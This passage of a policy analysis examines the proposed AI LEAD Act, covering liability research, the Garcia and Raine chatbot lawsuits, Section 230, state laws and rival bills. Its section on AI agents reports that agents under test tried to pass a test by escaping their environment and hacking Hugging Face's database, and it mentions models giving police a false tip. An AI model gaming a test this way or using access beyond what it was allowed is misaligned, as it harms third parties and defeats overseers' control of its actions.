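AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, and biologists use it widely in drug research. Barkley told Reason that it exists "because researchers were free to release and iterate on imperfect models in the open", and that strict liability would have discouraged such work.

AlphaFold is a poor example of the danger. A wrong prediction usually wastes a laboratory's time, and years of experiments and clinical trials separate it from any patient, so a claimant would have trouble showing that the system was "unreasonably dangerous". Reason mentions a better example in passing, a Johns Hopkins University method called R-Super for training AI to outline tumours, where a missed tumour could kill someone. Outlining takes a minute or two with the AI, while an unassisted radiologist needs at least half an hour. The third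 *Restatement of Torts* applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing products, but the bill's definition of a developer has no such limit and no exemption for small or non-commercial projects. A university team that posted a medical model online for free could therefore face strict liability. The Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* predicts that open-source communities would "retreat" under Blackburn's version.

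Cato worries most about private lawsuits. It argues that large laboratories can afford them, while a start-up may run short of money for its product even if it wins. Days before Durbin introduced the bill, Lyons (2025) wrote in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, for the American Enterprise Institute, that AI-specific penalties favour "well-resourced entities over start-ups and nonprofits". The fee rule makes this worse for small firms, because a successful claimant could recover attorney fees but a successful developer could not. Cato would prefer to leave enforcement to state attorneys general, which would make families depend on an official's willingness to take their case.

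The bill would also help small firms in some ways. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says that frontier developers use their contracts to push liability onto start-ups that cannot test or fix the underlying model. Section 201 would restrict such terms. The dismissal rule would protect many start-ups that only deploy a model, but not those that count as developers of their own apps.

### What studies of liability have found

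Economists have tested, mostly in medicine, whether liability discourages innovation. The best evidence for Barkley and Cato's position comes from *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). In 1990, Vitek, the leading maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and could afford to pay. Suits over silicone breast implants hit other suppliers at about the same time, and large suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market.

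Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials abroad, so a loss of interest among patients is unlikely to explain the decline. DuPont's own polymer research did not decline. Galasso and Luo estimated that the loss of new devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from greater safety. In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. The main results also appear in the version published in 2022.

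They say the same thing could happen in AI. A company that licenses its language model to a small therapy app earns little from that customer but could face a large claim if the app harms someone and the app's maker goes bankrupt. The company's easiest response would be to ban mental-health apps from using its model. The parallel is imperfect, because DuPont sold a raw material and did not help design the implants, while a model developer trains the behaviour that may cause the harm. An exemption like the one from 1998 would therefore be harder to justify for AI.

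In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo studied suits against the manufacturers themselves. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 and counted new products from applications to the Food and Drug Administration. Their data include 37 groups of lawsuits against 16 of the firms, totalling 215,483 cases. While a suit was under way, typically for about seven years, the defendant introduced roughly 40 per cent fewer new products in the category at issue. Competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less. The firms' other product lines and their patenting showed no decline. New products recovered soon after the litigation ended, and devices introduced afterwards had fewer and less severe reported problems.

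In their summary of this research, which Cato published, Galasso and Luo write that "surprisingly little empirical evidence" supports the view that liability chills innovation. They cite two earlier studies that suggest the opposite. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. Galasso and Luo found in 2017 that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, probably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment.

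These results weaken the claim that liability generally stops innovation, but they are less reassuring about AI. A device company sells separate products, so a suit over one type of implant can leave its other products unaffected. A general-purpose model serves many kinds of customer, so a slowdown in that single category could affect nearly everything a developer sells. Seven years is also a long time in this industry, given that ChatGPT has existed for only four. The 2024 study covers leading firms, so it cannot test Cato's concern about start-ups.

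Galasso and Luo also note that lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, since the change may suggest that the original was defective. Suits under the bill would go to federal court, where the rules of evidence generally bar claimants from using a later fix to prove a defect. But if the developer disputes that a safer design was feasible, claimants can use the fix to show that it was, and feasibility would be a central question in most design cases. A developer might therefore delay improvements that the sponsors want.

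Reason also fears that the bill would set the United States back in its AI race with China by making developers spend more time on precautions. The bill would also apply to Chinese systems on the American market. The Foundation for American Innovation, which dislikes most of Blackburn's draft, praises its rule requiring foreign developers to appoint an American agent, because delivering legal papers to a company in China is especially slow. Neither side offers evidence on how liability would affect the race.

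### A federal law in state territory

The foundation's main objection to the liability section is that product liability belongs to the states. Its article calls a separate federal right to sue "a departure from the American legal tradition" and quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* that "there is no federal general common law".

*Erie* does not block the bill, because it limits the law that federal judges make and expressly leaves room for acts of Congress. Congress can regulate products sold across state lines, so the objection is about policy. The gun and implant laws also dealt with product suits, but both restricted liability. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 is a narrow precedent for creating liability, since it lets people sue in federal court over injuries from knowing violations of federal safety rules. Lanphear recalls that an attempt at general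 federal rules in the 1980s failed because opponents filibustered it.

The foundation's policy argument is reasonable. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's September 2026 hearing that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to handle new situations, and that state tort law could already hold AI companies to account. But Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. A federal law would help families in states whose courts treat software as a service. Durbin and Hawley's bill would do this by adding a federal right to sue on top of state law, so companies would get neither the single national standard TechNet wants nor the purely state system the foundation defends.

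### Lanphear's drafting complaints

Lanphear objects that the bill's harms are too vague, and asks how courts would define reputational injury from an AI product. Defamation law already covers false statements that damage a reputation, but the Constitution limits it. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled out liability without fault for defaming a private person, at least on matters of public concern. If a chatbot falsely called someone a criminal, a strict liability claim under the bill could conflict with that rule. The sponsors could avoid this by removing reputational injury from the bill's list of harms, with little effect on the families who testified.

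Lanphear also calls the rule on safety laws "biased", because breaking such a law would establish a defect while obeying it would not rule one out. Section 4 of the third *Restatement* contains the same rule in nearly the same words. The usual justification is that safety laws set minimum standards, and a company may know of dangers that legislators missed. The rule could still be harsh for AI developers if states pass many detailed chatbot laws, because a minor violation could establish a defect in a federal case.

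The third complaint is that the bill's findings state as fact that chatbots exploited teenagers who then died. Lanphear points out that no court had established liability when Durbin introduced the bill. The findings do treat contested allegations as settled, and the sponsors could easily have called them allegations. But Congress doesn't need a verdict before it legislates, and a finding would not relieve any family of proving its own case.

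### Speech and past conduct

Reason says that the First Amendment currently protects social media companies from a duty of care over the speech their algorithms select, but that it is unclear whether AI companies have the same protection. Cato illustrates the practical worry with another part of Blackburn's draft, which would fine companies whose chatbots encourage suicide. It says courts would struggle to distinguish encouraging violence or self-harm from discussing it, and cautious companies would block too much, including information about counselling.

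According to its findings, the bill creates liability "without implicating expressive speech", but courts would decide whether that is true. The sponsors' position is easiest to defend when a family complains about a missing age check or a feature that keeps children online for hours, since a company can change those without changing what the chatbot may discuss. It is harder to defend when the complaint is about the chatbot's words, because making the design safer then means changing what the chatbot says. A court applying the alternative design test could consider Cato's concern by asking whether the proposed safeguard would also turn away people looking for help, but under strict liability it would have no clear way to do so.

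Barnes & Thornburg considers it unfair to apply the bill to past conduct. The unfairness is limited for negligence claims, because companies already had a general duty to take reasonable care. It is greater for strict liability and purely financial harm, which a developer may not have insured against or reflected in its prices.

Retroactive liability also fits badly with the sponsors' main argument, deterrence, because no lawsuit can change a design decision a company has already made. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make coal companies pay for lung disease in miners who had already left the industry. The Court accepted this as a way of spreading the costs of the disease, but said it would hesitate to approve retroactive liability as a deterrent. Durbin and Hawley would therefore do better to defend section 501 as compensation for families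 like those who testified.

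## Whether existing law or a different bill would do the job

Critics of the AI LEAD Act say current law already covers bad conduct by AI companies. Supporters reply that injured people have no dependable way to use it. The lawsuits so far give each side some support. A federal judge let the leading chatbot case go ahead under ordinary state law, but the parties settled before any appeals court reviewed the ruling.

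### The ruling in Garcia's case

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, and Google in a Florida federal court in 2024. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. Character argued that product liability law does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas" (quoted in George Mason University slides, 2026). It also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, as it had barred earlier suits over music, films and video games.

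Conway rejected most of these arguments in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. Conway accepted that the conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that the alleged defects had made them possible. That reasoning favours claimants, since a lawyer can trace almost any harmful conversation to a missing safeguard. But another judge could treat a complaint about a missing filter as a complaint about words.

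*Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, records that Conway rejected the First Amendment defence. But she said only that she was not prepared to call the chatbot's output speech at that stage, and the company could have raised the defence again with more evidence. She also allowed it to rely on its users' right to receive speech. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia and endorsed the bill under its former name, overstates the ruling by summarising it as holding that chatbot output is not protected speech because no human intended it.

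Google had argued that it did not make the app. According to Winston & Strawn, Conway held that Google could be liable as a component maker because Garcia alleged that it had helped build its models into Character.AI. That part of the ruling may matter to later families because Google can pay damages. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, so families with claims against it have to compete with its other creditors.

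At that stage a judge has to assume the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway never decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts either. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms. The settlement spared Garcia a trial but removed the best early chance for an appeals court to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

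### Raine and the later suits

In the Raine family's suit in California state court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argued that he had misused it in breach of its terms. On 3 February 2026, an order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) placed the suit in a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge manages similar cases from different counties. The proceeding began with twelve cases, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about how to harm themselves. One claimant, First County Bank, represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, so the cases already include harm to someone other than the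 user.

Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the group expected them to join the California proceeding. One of the four concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to a Tech Justice Law press release (2026). In November, Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) covered a suit alleging that Google's Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. No jury appears to have decided a case about a chatbot's role in a death.

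A Florida case tests whether an AI developer is liable when a user hurts someone else. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. The AI LEAD Act would leave much of that dispute to the courts.

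The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the main allegation in the October suits is that OpenAI claimed, particularly to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A deception claim doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, which supports the critics' argument that current law is adequate. But these suits mainly seek to punish and change the company's conduct, and a family that wants compensation usually needs its own claim. Courts in nine states will also consider many of the same allegations separately, and they may disagree.

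A family may still have a claim even if a court decides that an AI system is not a product. The California judge who refused to treat social media platforms as products still let the negligence claims against them continue. But state law excludes some harms altogether. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a New York federal court dismissed claims that a gambling company had designed its platform to be addictive, because New York product liability law requires a physical injury. A New Yorker who suffered a breakdown after months of using a chatbot could lose for the same reason. S. 2937 would help that person because it covers emotional distress.

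### Section 230

Under Section 230, an online service can't be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. A chatbot writes its own replies, so the company that built it looks more like an author than a host. The company could argue that the model learned from other people's text and responds to the user's prompt. That argument is more convincing when a chatbot repeats a passage from a website than when it invents a companion who talks a teenager out of asking for help.

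No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies from these suits. Character did not base its motion to dismiss Garcia's case on Section 230, so Judge Conway had no reason to rule on it. OpenAI raised it in its answer to the Raines' complaint. The closest guidance comes from social media cases. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reported that a California judge had again refused to let the platforms use Section 230 to avoid trial over harm to young users' mental health. Mondaq describes a wider trend of courts distinguishing claims about a platform's own design or warnings from claims about what users post. Families suing over chatbots have a stronger position than the social media claimants because no third party wrote the words at issue.

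S. 2937 does not amend Section 230, and none of Section 230's exceptions would cover the new federal claim. A developer sued under the bill could therefore raise the same Section 230 defence it raises now, and a court would have to reconcile the two statutes. The omission is odd, because Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI, and one sentence from that bill would have removed the doubt.

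### What the states are doing

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else shares the blame. The law creates no new right to sue and does not classify AI as a product, so claimants still have to prove much the same things as before.

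Air Canada tried a similar excuse when its chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay anyway, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm*. The tribunal reached that result without a special statute, which suggests that AB 316 mostly confirms what a sensible court would decide.

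Bills in Illinois and New York would go further. According to MultiState, they would apply product liability to AI systems that are unreasonably dangerous, lack adequate warnings or cause harm through flaws in their design. Those are close to the grounds in S. 2937, but each bill would help only people whose cases fall under that state's law. Other states are considering bills that would protect companies if they follow recognised risk-management practices, such as the voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A developer could therefore have a defence in one state that it lacks in another. S. 2937 would give everyone the same minimum rights, so these differences between states are a better argument for a federal right to sue than the claim that victims have no rights at present.

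### The administration's preference for existing law

In September and October 2026, the Trump administration began to present liability as its alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was that "creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. He said AI companies had asked for protection from lawsuits, and promised in response that the government would not become a "liability shield", according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. Days earlier, President Trump had written that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies.

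On 9 October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm. Stanciuc reported that the warning came after Anthropic admitted that models it was testing had given police a false tip. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) notes that the task force did not specify the consequences of failing to comply. Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Their argument supports the principle behind S. 2937, that makers should pay for harm, but not the need for Congress to pass the bill.

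The administration has also favored limits on AI liability and state AI laws. The Fulcrum described an earlier federal framework under which developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. The administration's executive order on state AI laws created a Justice Department task force to challenge some of them in court. The order does not mention product liability, and Leake & Andersson thought it unclear whether the administration would support S. 2937 or treat it as a burden on developers. Bessent's remarks don't settle that, because the administration could refuse to shield companies from liability without supporting a new claim for victims.

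Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wants companies to be liable but rejects liability as an argument against regulation. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the investor Mark Cuban's reply to Sacks that someone must still pass new laws or work out how to apply the old ones to AI. Existing law can replace regulation only if it works reliably, and nobody can yet show that it does.

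### Whether current law covers AI agents

The doubts about existing law are greatest for AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had tried to pass the test by escaping their test environment and breaking into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for that. But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person chose the target. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

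Weil's warning is more persuasive for criminal law than for civil claims. Negligence doesn't require intent, so a company that tests an agent carelessly may have to pay damages even if nobody meant any harm. Paul Ohm made a similar distinction at Hawley's September 2026 hearing. According to Roll Call, he said the need to prove intent could limit criminal cases, and he named the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices as a further basis for civil cases.

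Proving negligence would still be difficult. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington predicts that courts applying current law are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company's testing, monitoring or safeguards were inadequate, while the industry is still working out which precautions are reasonable. Anat Lior of Drexel University is more optimistic, giving the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software. Fault is less obvious when an agent spends hours on a task that its user described loosely, using one company's model inside another company's product.

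S. 2937 would help less with hacking by AI agents than its breadth suggests. The immediate victim is often a company, as Hugging Face was, and the bill appears to give businesses no right to sue. A customer of that company might have a claim if the agent exposed their data.

### The rival proposals

Blackburn's draft is the closest substitute, with the same four grounds for suing a developer. The main difference for liability is how the two bills treat state law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, the draft would override state AI regulatory frameworks, while S. 2937 would leave stronger state protections in place. The draft also addresses Section 230. Blackburn cosponsored S. 2937 a day after releasing her draft, so she evidently considered the two compatible.

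The Hawley-Murphy bill addresses hacking by AI agents. Before introducing it, Hawley said it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. But Stanciuc describes the bill as making developers liable if they fail to put "reasonable limits" on their models' hacking skills, which sounds much closer to negligence. That difference could determine whether a company like Hugging Face wins its case.

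Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act in October 2026. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. That would answer Calo's concern about negligence but also attract the objections that Cato and others make to strict liability.

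Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report that it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and still disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Such a duty could prevent some disasters, which lawsuits can do only indirectly, but it would not help a family in the Raines' position.

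The Future of Life Institute also concentrates on catastrophe, but wrote its model bill for state legislatures. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, activities for which the law has long made people pay for harm even when they were careful. S. 2937's strict liability ground requires a victim to prove a defect, but the model bill would not. It would apply only to harm involving at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would be liable, and universities and start-ups that only use such models would be exempt.

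The institute would measure those totals for each event or over any 12 months. Read broadly, the 12-month total could combine many separate deaths linked to one chatbot, which would bring suicide cases under a law aimed at bioweapons and power grid failures. Courts would have to decide whether unrelated deaths count together. For smaller harms, the institute has a companion bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) that would declare frontier models products under state law and treat their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model.

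| Proposal | Who could sue or enforce | Standard of fault | Harms covered | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, state attorneys general, US Attorney General | Negligence, broken warranty or strict liability | Physical, psychological, financial, reputational and property | Stronger state protections survive |
| Blackburn's draft | Private parties and attorneys general | Same four grounds | Includes physical harm and property damage | Overrides state AI rules |
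| Hawley-Murphy bill | Prosecutors and civil claimants | Recklessness, or failure to set reasonable limits | Hacking by AI agents | Unclear |
| CLAIM Act draft | Third parties harmed by AI | Liability despite reasonable care | Harm caused by AI agents | Unclear |
| Duty-of-care talks | Federal government; private suits unclear | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks | Overrides state AI laws |
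| Future of Life Institute model bill | Injured people and attorneys general | Strict liability without a defect | Catastrophic harm above set totals | Adds to existing state law |

Most of these proposals could operate alongside S. 2937, because they deal with different harms. The conflict is over whether to override state law. If Congress overrides "state AI laws", the effect will depend on whether the phrase covers only statutes written for AI, such as AB 316, or also the ordinary negligence and product liability law that the Raines' case relies on. A broad override without a federal right to sue would leave families worse off than they are now.
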